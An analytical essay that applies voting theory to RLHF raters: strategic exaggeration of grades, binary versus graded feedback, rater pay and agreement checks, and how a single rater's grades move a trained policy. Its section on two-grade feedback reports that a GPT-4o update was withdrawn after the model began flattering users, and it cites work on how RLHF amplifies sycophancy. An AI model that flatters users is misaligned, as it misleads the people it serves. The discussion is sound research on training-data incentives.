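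Without such restrictions, the guarantee fails. Núñez (2010), in *Condorcet Consistency of Approval Voting*, constructed an approval equilibrium in which a candidate loses even though more than half of the voters rank that candidate first. These voters all approve of their favourite, so another candidate can win only if some of them approve of that candidate too. Their votes together defeat their favourite, although each vote is a best reply to beliefs that the result bears out.

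Such failures seem to be very rare. In *Voter coordination in elections*, Durand, Macé and Núñez (2023) proved that with three candidates, if a Condorcet winner exists, at least one approval equilibrium elects that candidate. They then generated 10,000 random electorates and computed every equilibrium in which voters' ballots depend only on the order of their preferences. Among electorates with a Condorcet winner, just 0.1% had such an equilibrium that elected another candidate. In the other main kind of equilibrium, some voters' ballots depend on how much they like their second choice. They proved that the Condorcet winner always wins in this kind if opinions of second choices are spread symmetrically, and in the same way for every group of voters.

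They also simulated election campaigns in which some voters revise their ballots after each poll. When a Condorcet winner existed, that candidate won 99.96% of the time under approval voting, compared with 66.1% under plurality. The simulations started from random polls, which put plurality voting at a disadvantage, because under it a candidate who starts in third place never recovers. When there was no Condorcet winner, only 19.3% of the approval campaigns reached a stable result. A developer whose raters' majority preferences form a cycle could not expect strategic approvals to give a stable answer.

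In these simulations, about a third of voters (34.3%) decided whether to approve of their second choice based on how much they liked that candidate, which no voter does under Laslier's leader rule. In an earlier version of the paper, Durand, Macé and Núñez reported that every stable approval equilibrium in their model violates Myerson and Weber's ordering condition. The equivalence theorem relies on that condition, so its proof does not apply to Poisson games without changes. Graded and approval ballots would probably still behave similarly in Poisson games, since a strategic voter's best ballot is extreme for the same reasons. However, a mixture of extreme ballots could change the chances of close races even when the expected totals stay the same.

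These results are all about majorities, but a developer may care more about average quality. *The welfare consequences of strategic behaviour under approval and plurality voting* (Lehtinen, 2008) uses simulations to measure how often approval voting elects the candidate with the highest total utility. Each simulated election had three candidates and 2,001 voters, who received imperfect information about the candidates' support. Approval voting did relatively well whether voters calculated their best ballot or approved of every candidate they thought better than average. Lehtinen attributes this to second approvals, which carry information about how strongly voters feel because broadly liked candidates collect more of them than candidates who face strong opposition.

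Raters may also disagree because they know different things, as when they check an answer for factual errors. Everyone then wants the same result, but each person has only part of the evidence. Ahn and Oliveros (2016) proved in *Approval Voting and Scoring Rules with Common Values* that if any scoring rule has equilibria that pool this evidence successfully in large electorates, approval voting has them too. Of the theorems about elections, this is perhaps the most useful for AI training, since many grading tasks are more like checking an answer than choosing a president.

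### What a crowd of yes-or-no marks can convey

If raters have different standards, the share of good marks on a two-grade scale can show how good an output is, even though each mark records only one of two grades.

Grades here run from 0 to 1, and a rater who thinks an output deserves a grade g marks it good if g is above their cut-off. If cut-offs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the rater marks it good with probability g. The expected share of good marks then equals the mean of the grades raters would have given, so an output with a mean grade of 0.6 should get good marks from about 60% of raters. Núñez and Laslier used the same arithmetic to replace the ballot 10, 6, 0 with a mixture of two kinds of extreme ballot, 60% of which approve of B.

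Treating grades as approval votes loses a little accuracy even with the large crowd it needs. In *Approval Voting*, Weber rated voting rules on a scale where choosing a winner at random scores 0% and always choosing the candidate with the highest average utility scores 100%. With three candidates, many voters, utilities drawn uniformly from a fixed range and no information about how others will vote, approval voting scores 87.5% and plurality voting 75%. Weber does not report a figure for honest graded ballots, where each voter gives the best candidate 1, the worst 0 and the middle one a score that reflects its relative utility, but the same method gives about 91.3%. By this measure, the extra detail in honest grades adds less than four percentage points.

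Weber also found a rule that reaches 90.1% with voters who choose their best ballot. Each voter gives one candidate 4 points, another either 3 or 1, and the third 0. The rule does not allow 4, 4, 0 or 4, 0, 0, so even a voter who exaggerates as much as possible has to give the middle candidate 3 or 1. A developer can therefore get strategic raters to use middle grades by restricting the ballot, although this again requires each rater to grade several outputs together.

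Weber's measure counts only the voters' opinions. But a developer's raters are usually a small sample of a much larger public, and the two-grade scale adds serious noise when the voters are a sample.

Suppose an output's mean grade is 0.6 and raters' grades have a standard deviation of 0.2. The variance per rater is 0.2², or 0.04. If the same raters mark the output good or bad, 60% of them will mark it good, and the variance per rater is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The variance of an average is the variance per rater divided by the number of raters, so the developer needs six times as many raters to get the same precision from good-or-bad marks as from grades.

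How much the developer loses depends on how far the raters agree. The table keeps the mean at 0.6 and assumes evenly spread cut-offs.

| Standard deviation of grades | Variance per grade | Variance per good-or-bad mark | Extra raters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 24 times as many |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 6 times as many |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 1.5 times as many |

A second decimal adds little when raters disagree strongly, because their grades are already near the ends of the scale. When raters nearly agree, a few grades are enough to decide the result, but good-or-bad marks still vary with each rater's cut-off. Strategic raters produce the same noise on a graded scale because they use only its two ends, so the sixfold saving is available only if raters grade honestly.

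To distinguish an output with a mean of 0.6 from one with a mean of 0.5, a developer might want the difference to be twice its standard error. If different raters judge each output and grades have a standard deviation of 0.2, this takes 32 raters per output when they give grades, or 196 when they only mark good or bad. HelpSteer2 had about three raters per output. With three good-or-bad marks each, the better output would score higher 44% of the time, tie 31% of the time and lose 25% of the time.

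Cut-offs may not be evenly spread, either. If every rater has a cut-off of 0.5, an output that everyone thinks deserves 0.6 gets 100% good marks, as does one that everyone considers perfect. Strategic cut-offs can distort the result even more, because they depend on which output a rater expects to win. In an invented example, a large crowd judges three outputs. Everyone expects L to win and X to come second, and strategic raters follow the leader rule.

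| | L | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters' opinions | 0.5 from everyone | 0.55 from 45%, 0 from 55% | 1 from 30%, 0.45 from 70% |
| Mean of honest grades | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.62 |
| Good marks, evenly spread cut-offs | 50% | 25% | 62% |
| Good marks, leader rule | 55% | 45% | 30% |

L wins and X comes second, as the raters expected. Yet Y comes last, despite having the highest mean grade by a wide margin. The leader rule ignores intensity, so the 30% who think Y is perfect have no more influence than if they thought it barely better than L.

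A defender of the two-grade scale can fairly reply that strategic raters would produce the same ranking on a scale from 0 to 10, so the example is an argument against strategic rating on either scale. With honest raters, though, the graded scale would have chosen Y, so the case for two grades depends on how many raters are strategic. If nearly all are, the middle grades are useless and a simpler form works just as well. If very few are, the developer pays for six times as many raters to prevent a problem that hardly exists. The fairness argument is strongest in a mixed group, where a strategic minority gains influence that the honest majority loses.

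Collecting grades also keeps more options open. A developer can later convert grades into good and bad marks by choosing a cut-off, and can compare several cut-offs, but cannot recover grades from marks. The converted marks would not reproduce the ones raters would have given, since each rater would have chosen their own cut-off. But the conversion would limit the effect of exaggeration, because with a cut-off of 5, a 10 would count the same as a 7.

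### Two-grade feedback in training

Some AI training already uses two-grade feedback because it is convenient. The best-known source is the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in chatbots. In May 2025, OpenAI explained that it had used these ratings as an additional reward signal in an update to GPT-4o the month before. It had withdrawn the update within days because the model had started flattering users. OpenAI concluded that its changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI did not attribute the problem to strategic rating. Users can sincerely like being flattered, and a two-grade scale does not prevent sincere ratings from rewarding the wrong thing.

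Researchers have also designed training methods for this kind of data. Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a policy directly on outputs labeled desirable or undesirable, without pairs or a separate reward model. A developer who wants a reward model can train one to predict the probability of a thumbs-up. If the model fits the data well, it predicts the share of raters who would approve of an output, which is that output's score in an approval election.

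## The case that raters are not voters

A sceptic can compare people who grade AI outputs to exam markers. Nobody expects a marker to mark down a good paper so that a favourite candidate can come top. Voting theory predicts extreme grades from someone who wants a particular output to win, but most paid raters probably just want to finish the work and get paid.

Exaggerating helps only a rater who cares about the result, has some power to change it and knows roughly how others are grading. Paid raters seem unlikely to meet any of these conditions. They judge answers to other people's prompts, for a model they may never use. In a pool of about 1,000 people, like the one behind HelpSteer2, the average rater supplies about a thousandth of the grades, so even a determined rater can hardly expect to change the finished model noticeably. Raters also usually grade without knowing what grades the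 others gave.

Raters' ignorance of how others will grade is the least reliable of these protections. A strategic voter who knows nothing about the other voters still gives the top grade to everything better than average. Ignorance is a better protection when raters are scoring a single output. A rater who thinks a response deserves a 3 would write 0 if they expected the others to write 6, and would exaggerate upwards if they expected the others to write 1. If they had no idea which way the others leaned, they might as well write 3. Conitzer and colleagues accept that voters who know less about each other may have less incentive to manipulate, but warn that developers often can't guarantee such ignorance, just as they can't rely on secrecy to keep a computer secure. So the sceptic's case depends mainly on what raters care about.

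Whether raters resemble voters also depends on what developers want them for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, so that the right grade is whatever the designers would have given. They may supply evidence, for example about whether an answer is true. Or they may have authority, as a representative group with some right to decide how the system behaves. Only a rater with authority is much like a voter. A rater who stands in for the designers is more like an exam marker, and should not promote a favourite output. According to Halpern and colleagues, standard training methods treat raters as interchangeable and their conflicting preferences as noisy readings of one underlying truth, which also fits markers better than voters.

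### Four things a rater might want to move

Raters who do distort their grades may have quite different aims. The table sorts them by aim and applies each aim to the same rater, who thinks an output deserves a 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it a 6. The sorting is inferred from voting theory and from how companies pay raters, and nobody seems to have tested it on real raters.

| What the rater wants to move | Predicted distortion | This rater's grade |
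|---|---|---|
| Which output wins | Top and bottom grades only | 0 or 10, depending on the rival outputs |
| How the trained model behaves | The same exaggeration on every output that shares some feature | 0 or 10, depending on the feature |
| The published score of this output | Whatever brings the average closest to the rater's opinion | 0 |
| Their own pay and standing | Towards the grade that other raters or a checker will give | 6 |

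A rater who cares about the model's behaviour has little interest in any single output. For example, someone who dislikes cautious answers would mark them down on every prompt, hoping the reward model learns the pattern. A rater who cares about this output's published score would ideally give it −3, so the best available grade is 0.

Raters who care about pay can also distort grades by saving effort. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) models a rater who compares two answers and either gives them full attention or in effect tosses a coin. Suppose 80% of attentive raters would prefer answer A, and raters are attentive 60% of the time. Then A wins 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 68% of the comparisons. Coin-tossing moves results towards an even split, unlike exaggeration, which pushes grades apart.

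Careless grades aren't always random, though. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that tired or unmotivated raters may simply favour longer answers, a habit the reward model can then learn. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that prolonged psychological strain could shift many raters' preferences in the same direction, a shift that averaging would not remove. It proposes ways to look for this effect but has not yet tested them. The raters in both cases aren't trying to change the result.

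### How developers hire, instruct and pay raters

Large developers get many of their raters through contractors. The Nation (2025) reported an estimate that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers at seven to ten contractors. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) reports that for a 2022 training project, Anthropic mainly hired US workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and selected the most prolific. By the time of its Claude 3 models, Anthropic was using outside companies to recruit and manage workers.

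*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by AWU-CWA, a union for Alphabet workers, and TechEquity, an advocacy group, is the fullest recent account of these jobs in the United States. In 2025 they surveyed 160 data workers, whose jobs included rating AI answers, writing, and moderating content. The median wage was $15 an hour and the median time in the job was one year. The survey spread through social media and worker networks, so it may have attracted people with complaints.

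A researcher writing for ADM+S, an Australian research centre, found that a few specialists in rich countries earn A$400–800 an hour, while most of the workers interviewed did general tasks and normally earned as little as A$6 a day.

Academic projects publish more exact terms than companies do. For *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025), researchers paid Mechanical Turk workers one cent for each comparison of two AI answers. At that rate, a worker would have to finish one every five seconds to earn the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. *Beyond Fact Retrieval* (2025) describes a better-paid job, which offered $5 for 40 items that should take at most half an hour, or 45 seconds each.

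In AWU-CWA and TechEquity's survey, 69% of workers also had to meet an estimated time per task, and more than half of those said it was often too short for accurate work. One worker described having to review videos that could last three hours while being paid for only five minutes. Such terms give workers a strong reason to rate quickly and little reason to figure out which output is close to winning.

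Instructions can also discourage raters from thinking like voters. Coyne says that a question such as "Which best fits company policy?" asks raters to apply somebody else's standard. Asking instead whether the system should be able to produce an output at all draws their attention to the grade's effect. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) presents interfaces that lead people to express preferences in the way the training algorithm assumes.

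### Checks and penalties

Developers and researchers often check raters with test questions whose answers they already know. Amazon Mechanical Turk's guide for employers, *Review Policy Use Cases*, gives the example of a batch of 20 photos, five of which have known answers, where a worker passes by getting four of the five right. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) hid test questions among the tasks, at a rate of 5–10%, and rejected the work of anyone who failed them. *Beyond Fact Retrieval* admitted only applicants who got nine out of ten trial items right.

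Other checks compare raters with one another. Under an older version of Amazon Mechanical Turk's *HIT Review Policies*, an employer could have the platform automatically reject a worker whose answers matched the majority's too rarely. Edelman, Moss and Rosenzweig, of the research company CloudResearch, explain that rejection cost the worker their pay for the task and lowered their approval rating. Many employers set a minimum rating for their tasks, and the study that paid one cent per comparison required 95%. Amazon permanently closed the marketplace on September 30, 2026 (Amazon Mechanical Turk, *Closure FAQs*, 2026), but researchers were still reporting data from it in 2025.

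Agreement is also used to select raters and to prompt them to review their labels. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that OpenAI selected raters for GPT-3 who agreed with each other at a high rate. In *AfriGuard* (2026), a safety project for African languages, three native speakers labelled the data in each language. Where agreement was low, the project team told the raters so and asked them to review their labels, without saying which ones were in dispute. Agreement then rose to a substantial level. Some raters may have corrected mistakes and some may have moved towards what they thought the others had said, but the agreement score can't be used to tell which happened.

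Wang and colleagues drop outlying grades from their datasets, so a rater who is alone in exaggerating may lose all influence over that item, even if they lose no pay. The practice is common but not universal. For its 2022 project, Anthropic wrote that it "did not filter workers based on agreement" or on other direct measures of quality.

*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers about data labeling, describes workers in poorer countries who hide their own views and guess "what the requester wants" because they fear not getting paid. Guessing is also hard, since 86% of workers in a survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity said the standards for remaining in good standing were somewhat or very unclear. Of those who had been suspended, 88% were not paid during the suspension.

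### What pay for agreement does to a grade

A rater who fears standing out has a reason to move towards the other raters, whereas a strategic voter moves towards the ends of the scale. Consider again the rater who thinks a response deserves a 3 and expects others to write 6. Suppose they dislike departing from their own opinion and dislike departing from the others' grades, give the two equal weight, and measure both by squared distance. They choose the grade x that makes

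(x − 3)² + (x − 6)²

as small as possible. The slope of this expression is 2(x − 3) + 2(x − 6), which is zero at x = 4.5. So the rater writes 4.5, or 4 or 5 if the scale has only whole numbers. If they wanted to move the average instead, they would write 0.

Changing the weights doesn't reverse the direction. If agreement gets a share w of the total weight, the best grade is 3 + 3w, which runs from 3 for a rater who ignores the others to 6 for one who cares only about matching them. With equal weights, a rater who thinks the others are equally likely to write 4 or 8 chooses 4.5, the same grade as if they were certain to write 6. If the company instead pays a fixed bonus to anyone within one point of the others, the rater either writes 5, the nearest grade that earns the bonus, or gives it up and writes 3.

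Shading of this kind can leave the average intact. Suppose three raters hold opinions of 3, 6 and 6. Each gives equal weight to their own opinion and to matching the average of the other two grades, which they guess correctly. They write 4.2, 5.4 and 5.4. The mean is still 5, as with honest grades, but the gap between the dissenter and the others has shrunk from 3 points to 1.2. A developer who saw only these grades would think the raters nearly agreed.

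Shared misconceptions do more damage. If all three raters think an answer deserves a 3, but each expects the others to be impressed by its length and write 6, they all write 4.5. The average is then a point and a half too high, and agreement is perfect. (Some payment schemes try to reward honesty instead of conformity.)

This weakens the case for collecting only good-or-bad marks. Raters who adjust their grades towards one another's use the middle of the scale more, and their middle grades still give some information about what they think. Removing those grades would protect the developer against a distortion these raters have no reason to introduce.

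### Raters who do have a stake

The sceptic's argument is much weaker for people affected by the result, the largest group of whom are chatbot users. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that users' feedback informs the reward model for the next round of training, so someone who presses thumbs-down may hope to change the product they use. Users also don't risk losing wages if they disagree with everyone else. Most of them are probably just expressing pleasure or annoyance, as the people who liked GPT-4o's flattery presumably were, but nothing discourages them from exaggerating.

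Members of the public may also take part in decisions about a model's values. Coyne compares raters with authority to a "mini-legislature" whose decisions bind the developer to some extent, and argues that they should be a random or representative sample of the population. Conitzer and colleagues suggest borrowing selection methods from citizens' assemblies. These raters are voters whose preferences the developer wants to know, so penalizing them for disagreeing would defeat the purpose, and Coyne considers agreement scores inappropriate here. But without such penalties, these raters can exaggerate more freely.

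Theorists of strategic rating most often seem to have activists in mind. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) suggests that raters might systematically misreport their preferences to strengthen particular biases and promote narratives they favour, but it presents this as a possibility rather than an observed behaviour. Competitors have an equally clear motive, since a company would gain from spoiling a rival's training data, but they get little attention in research on raters.

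More is known about experts whose own field is affected. For *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, the Reuters Institute interviewed four freelance journalists who had done this kind of work. Khaleda Khan, who spent six months correcting the chatbot Grok for xAI, wondered at the time whether she was helping to build her own replacement. Darius Osborne, who labels AI-generated material for Meta, often thinks the same about his job. Both had struggled to find staff jobs in journalism and valued the steady income from the AI work. None of the four described grading dishonestly, although people who had done so might not tell a reporter.

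In AWU-CWA and TechEquity's survey of data workers, 36% believed they were training AI to replace their own jobs, and 52% believed they were training it to replace other people's. This belief could give someone a reason to sabotage the work, but the workers quoted in the report complain about pay, time limits and poor instructions, and many take pride in doing the job well.

Having a stake can also make people more careful. Munir and colleagues found research in which volunteers labeled specialist material more accurately than paid workers, apparently because they were interested in the subject and weren't rushing. An expert who cares whether a model gives sound medical advice may only want to grade it correctly. A developer who excluded everyone with an interest in the outcome would lose these people along with the manipulators.

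### A few exaggerators among honest raters

Even if the sceptic is right about nearly all raters, the remaining few can decide a close result. Suppose 100 raters grade two outputs from 0 to 10. Ninety-eight of them are sincere and put A ahead of B by 0.2 points on average, which gives A a total lead of 19.6 points. The other two want B to win, so they each give B a 10 and A a 0. Their grades favour B by 20 points, so B wins by 0.4. If they had honestly given B a 6 and A a 5, A would have won by 17.6 points.

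This is possible because the other 98 raters are sincere, and honest grades for two similar outputs lie close together. Paying raters for agreement can make it even easier. If it led the sincere raters to move all their grades halfway towards the middle of the scale, A's average lead would fall to 0.1 points. A's total lead from 99 sincere raters would then be only 9.9 points, which a single exaggerator could overturn.

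The usual checks may not catch such a person. Liu and colleagues recommend test questions that look like ordinary tasks but have highly certain answers. In an experiment on Prolific, a site that recruits people for paid research, these questions revealed raters' behaviour better than standard attention checks did. But questions with such certain answers are easy, so someone who exaggerates only about middling outputs can get every one right. The questions therefore measure effort and may not detect strategy at all.

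If several people grade the same output, dropping outlying grades works better against a lone exaggerator than against a group or one person with several accounts. Conitzer and colleagues mention multiple accounts as a reason to study rules under which nobody gains by taking part more than once. Such rules matter more for open feedback from users than for a vetted team of employees. Employees tend to be the raters whom developers control most and who have the least reason to exaggerate.

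How much harm one person can do also depends on the training method. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proves that, in its model of training, a single strategic rater can make existing methods produce almost arbitrarily worse policies.

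## What changes when grades train a model, and when few raters grade each output

In an election, a ballot changes the result only if the race is close. When grades train a model, every grade changes the result a little, because the policy gives each output some probability and a higher score raises that probability. The election argument for extreme grades relied on close races, so it needs a new basis for raters who care how the model will behave.

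### A rater's gain without a tie

If training finds the exact optimum, an output's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(β · R), where β is again the strength of training and R is now the mean of n raters' grades. *EXACT* (2026) derives this formula step by step, but like several other papers, it writes 1/β where we write β. For now, we assume that each output has its own score and that the reward model reproduces the mean grade exactly.

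No published work on RLHF seems to state what this formula implies for a single rater's best grades, but the derivation is short. Raising one's own grade for output y by a small amount d raises the mean by d/n, which multiplies y's weight by about 1 + βd/n. The probabilities must still add up to 1, so the probability that y gains comes from all the other outputs, in proportion to what they had. The rater benefits if y is better than what it displaces. Per grade point, the gain in the rater's expected utility is

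(β/n) × π(y) × (u(y) − E[u]),

where π(y) is the probability of y under the trained policy, u(y) is how much the rater likes y, and E[u] is the average of u over everything the policy might produce. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general result. When training pushes gently, the average of any measurable behaviour shifts by β times its covariance with the reward. The rater's formula is the case where the "behaviour" is the rater's own utility and the extra reward goes to one output.

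The sign of the gain depends only on whether y is better than the policy's average, so the rater should give the top grade to every output above the average and the bottom grade to every output below it. The table applies this rule to a rater with utilities of 10, 6 and 0 under two policies.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| **Policy 0.5, 0.3, 0.2** (average utility 6.8) | | | |
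| Value of a grade point, in units of β/n | 1.60 | −0.24 | −1.36 |
| Best grade | top | bottom | bottom |
| **Policy 0.2, 0.3, 0.5** (average utility 3.8) | | | |
| Value of a grade point, in units of β/n | 1.24 | 0.66 | −1.90 |
| Best grade | top | top | bottom |

Suppose there are three raters, the scale runs from 0 to 10, β = 1, and these policies result when the rater honestly gives B a 6. Under the first policy, changing the 6 to a 0 raises the rater's expected utility from 6.8 to about 7.1. Under the second, changing it to a 10 raises expected utility from 3.8 to 4.8. The rater is certain to get these gains, even if no two outputs tie.

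The formula describes small changes, but for a rater who knows the other grades, the conclusion also holds for large ones. Raising B's grade always moves the average towards B's utility and away from the average of the remaining outputs. The direction is the same all along the scale, so the best grade is at one end, whether there are three raters or 3,000. The only refinement is that the cut-off is the average under the finished policy, which includes the effect of the rater's own grades.

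The result has the same form as Weber's rule for voters, with π(y) replacing the weight for how strong a contender each candidate was. Weber needed a special assumption about close races to get a single cut-off, but here the cut-off follows from the training formula. A rater therefore never has a reason to give a worse output the top grade and a better one the bottom grade, as a voter sometimes does.

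When β is very large, training works like an ordinary election, because the policy produces the highest-scoring output almost every time. The other outputs have almost no probability, and the winner's utility is almost equal to the average, so every gain is close to zero unless two outputs are nearly tied.

The cut-off can also move when a project trains in several rounds. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), running k rounds, each starting from the previous round's policy, should in theory lead to the same policy as a single round with k times the push. Suppose A, B and C have mean grades of 7, 6 and 5 in every round, β is 0.1, and the starting policy gives them equal probability. For the rater with utilities of 10, 6 and 0, the policy's average is 5.7 after one round and 6.3 after three. B's utility of 6 is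 above the first average but below the second, so a rater looking only at the current round would give B the top grade at first and the bottom grade later.

Huang and Kannan (2012), in *The Exponential Mechanism for Social Welfare*, describe a procedure that picks each outcome with a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reported value. This matches the RLHF optimum when the starting policy gives every output the same probability. They note that without payments the procedure is only approximately truthful. The approximation improves with more raters. On a scale from 0 to 4 with β = 1, one of 1,000 raters can change the probability of any output by at most 0.8%, while one of three raters might change it by a factor of up to 14. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, prove for a similar model that a group with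 unequal preferences gains by understating the value of its least favourite output if that value is above zero, whatever the other groups report.

### Elections in which every vote counts a little

In some political economy models, votes shift policy gradually, which resembles training more closely than a contest for one seat does. In *A Spatial Voting Model where Proportional Rule Leads to Two-Party Equilibria*, De Sinopoli and Iannantuoni (2001) place parties along a line, and the final policy is the average of their positions, weighted by vote share. Each voter wants that policy to be as close as possible to their own ideal point. In a large electorate, almost everyone to the left of the outcome votes for the leftmost party and almost everyone to the right votes for the rightmost one, because those votes move the policy furthest, and moderate parties get practically no votes. The outcome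 is therefore the voters' cut-off, just as the model's own average is the rater's cut-off.

Their theorem makes an exception for voters whose ideal point is very close to the outcome, since an extreme vote could pull the policy past that point. The exception covers at most a hundredth of the distance between the two extreme parties on either side when there are 100 voters, and a third when there are three. A rater can overshoot in this way if they want a particular mixture of outputs, but not if they only want better ones. For example, someone who thinks a model should give cautious answers half of the time would stop exaggerating once the share was about right.

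In Weber's split majority, voters' expectations alone decided which of two similar candidates won. This problem may disappear when each vote shifts the outcome gradually. *Poisson voting games under proportional rule* (De Sinopoli and Meroni, 2021) studies elections with two parties and an uncertain number of voters, and proves that there is exactly one equilibrium whatever the expected number of voters.

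Their theorem doesn't cover RLHF, but the rater's formula can be applied directly to Weber's example. Two groups, each with 30% of the raters, have utilities for three outputs of 10, 9, 0 and 9, 10, 0 respectively. The other 40% want only the third output. Assume many raters, a scale from 0 to 10 and a starting policy that produces each output equally often. At β = 0.5, if both 30% groups give the first two outputs a 10, the average grades are 6, 6 and 4, and the policy produces the outputs 42%, 42% and 16% of the time. The first group's average utility is then 8.0. Its second choice is worth more than that, at 9, so the group is right to give that output a 10. This holds even if everybody expects one of the first two outputs to be well ahead.

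At β = 2, the same grades would give the two majority outputs a combined 99% of the probability. The first group's average utility would be 9.4, so its second choice, at 9, would fall below the cut-off. Each group would want to mark down the other's favourite, and Weber's self-fulfilling results would return. The change happens at a β of about 1.1. How much raters' expectations distort their grades therefore depends partly on a training setting they probably don't know.

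Some election outcomes depend on both the winner and the margin. In *The Marginal Voter's Curse* (Herrera, Llorente-Saguer and McMurray, 2018), each vote shifts policy slightly, and policy also jumps when a party passes 50% of the vote. As the electorate grows, the chance of causing the jump becomes unimportant compared with the small shifts, and voters behave as if only the shifts existed.

Herrera and colleagues also find a reason for some people to abstain. Suppose most voters want the same thing, but some know little about which party is better. The better party is usually ahead, and a vote for the trailing party changes the vote shares more than a vote for the leader, so an uninformed vote does harm on average. Likewise, a rater who can't tell whether an answer is accurate might help most by skipping it, but can't do so if the form requires a grade for every answer.

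### How a reward model spreads a grade

Real reward models learn patterns that many outputs share, so grading one output also affects the scores of similar outputs. *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (2025) uses a common simplification, in which the reward is a weighted sum of an output's features.

Suppose the only feature is whether an answer is cautious, and the model gives every cautious answer a predicted score equal to the average grade of the cautious answers in the data. A rater who supplies one in 1,000 of those grades, and lowers each grade they give by two points, lowers that predicted score by 0.002. If half of the policy's answers would otherwise be cautious and β is 5, the share falls from 50% to 49.75%. This change is too small for anyone to notice, which supports the sceptic's view that one person in a large pool has little to gain.

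The same rater has much more influence on a specialist topic that few others grade. If the reward model treats cautious answers on that topic separately, and the rater supplies a third of their grades, then lowering each of those grades by two points reduces the predicted score by 0.67. The share of cautious answers then falls from 50% to about 3%. The rater's influence might still look tiny when averaged over the whole dataset.

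How far the policy moves also depends on how often the model already shows the behaviour. Shapira and colleagues show that, for a behaviour an output either has or lacks, the shift is proportional to the share of outputs that have it times the share that lack it. A model that is cautious half of the time would respond to a small change in reward about five times as strongly as one that is cautious 5% of the time. Raters therefore have the least influence over behaviour that the model almost always or almost never shows.

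Because of spillover, a rater has to add up a grade's effects on every output it will move, which can mean marking down a good answer. Suppose the policy's average utility to the rater is 6. Output Y has utility 8 and probability 0.1, and output Z has utility 2 and probability 0.3. Both are flattering, and a higher grade for Y raises both of their reward-model scores equally. Raising Y's score gains the rater 0.1 × (8 − 6) = 0.2, but raising Z's loses 0.3 × (6 − 2) = 1.2, so the rater should give Y the bottom grade. In this simple model the best grades are still at the ends of the scale, but they no longer follow the rater's order of preference. A developer who looked only at Y might mistake its grade of 0 for carelessness.

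### Filters and shortlists

Some developers use scores to choose training examples. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), for example, a reward model picks one response from a pool of candidates for each prompt, and the researchers then train the policy on the responses it picked. This is much closer to an election, because a slightly higher score matters only if it changes which response wins. The same applies to best-of-N selection, which Shapira and colleagues also analyse. In that method, a system generates N answers to a prompt and returns the one with the highest reward.

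A developer could instead keep every output whose mean grade reaches a fixed cut-off, so that each output is kept or dropped independently of the others. A rater who judges each output on its own merits then doesn't need to guess how others will grade. They give a 4 to outputs they want to keep and a 0 to those they want to drop. This is the exception to Gibbard's theorem for decisions with only two possible results. Raters still have a reason to exaggerate, since an honest 2 is never better than both a 4 and a 0.

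With few raters, the cut-off also determines whether a single rater can reject an output or guarantee its acceptance. Suppose three raters use a scale from 0 to 4 and the developer keeps outputs with a mean of at least 3, which requires a total of 9. A single 0 excludes any output, since the other two raters can give at most 8 points. With a cut-off of 1, an output needs only 3 points, so a single 4 guarantees that the developer keeps it.

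A rater who cares about the average quality of the examples the developer keeps must again guess how others have graded. This rater wants to add an output only if it is better than the average of the other kept examples, which depends on everyone else's grades.

It also returns if the developer keeps a fixed number of outputs. *Strategic Voting in Multi-Winner Elections with Approval Balloting* (Laslier and Van der Straeten, 2016) works out the best ballot when a large electorate fills several seats. Voters should compare each expected winner with the strongest expected loser, and each expected loser with the weakest expected winner.

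Suppose a developer keeps the best two of four outputs, and a rater expects them to rank P, Q, R, S, from first to last. The rater's utilities are 6 for P, 0 for Q, 10 for R and 5 for S. If P loses its place, it will most likely be to R, which the rater prefers, so the rater gives P the bottom grade. If S gains a place, it will most likely be from Q, which the rater likes least, so the rater gives S the top grade. The rater therefore grades S above P despite preferring P. Laslier and Van der Straeten show that such reversals can occur whenever there are at least two seats and at least two losing candidates.

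### Seven voters and a useful middle grade

The large-election argument assumes that each extra point on a ballot has the same value as the last. Núñez and Laslier, who proved that score voting and approval voting are equivalent in large elections, also constructed a small election in which this assumption fails. Seven voters grade three candidates from 0 to 2, and the highest total wins. Tied candidates are equally likely to win.

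| Voters | Utilities for A, B, C | Grades for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 6, 1, 0 | 2, 0, 0 |
| Two | 0, 6, 1 | 0, 2, 1 |
| One | 0, 1, 6 | 0, 0, 2 |
| One | 0, 3, 6 | 0, *x*, 2, where *x* is 0, 1 or 2 with equal chance |

The last voter is willing to choose *x* at random because all three grades give the same expected utility, 3. The two voters with utilities of 0, 6 and 1 give C the middle grade. Each expects the other six ballots to give A 6 points, C 5, and B 2, 3 or 4. The voter's own two points bring B to 4, 5 or 6. The next table shows the effect of each grade these two voters could give C.

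| Grade for C | If *x* is 0 or 1 | If *x* is 2 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A wins: 0 | A and B tie: 3 | 1.00 |
| 1 | A and C tie: 0.5 | All three tie: 2.33 | 1.11 |
| 2 | C wins: 1 | C wins: 1 | 1.00 |

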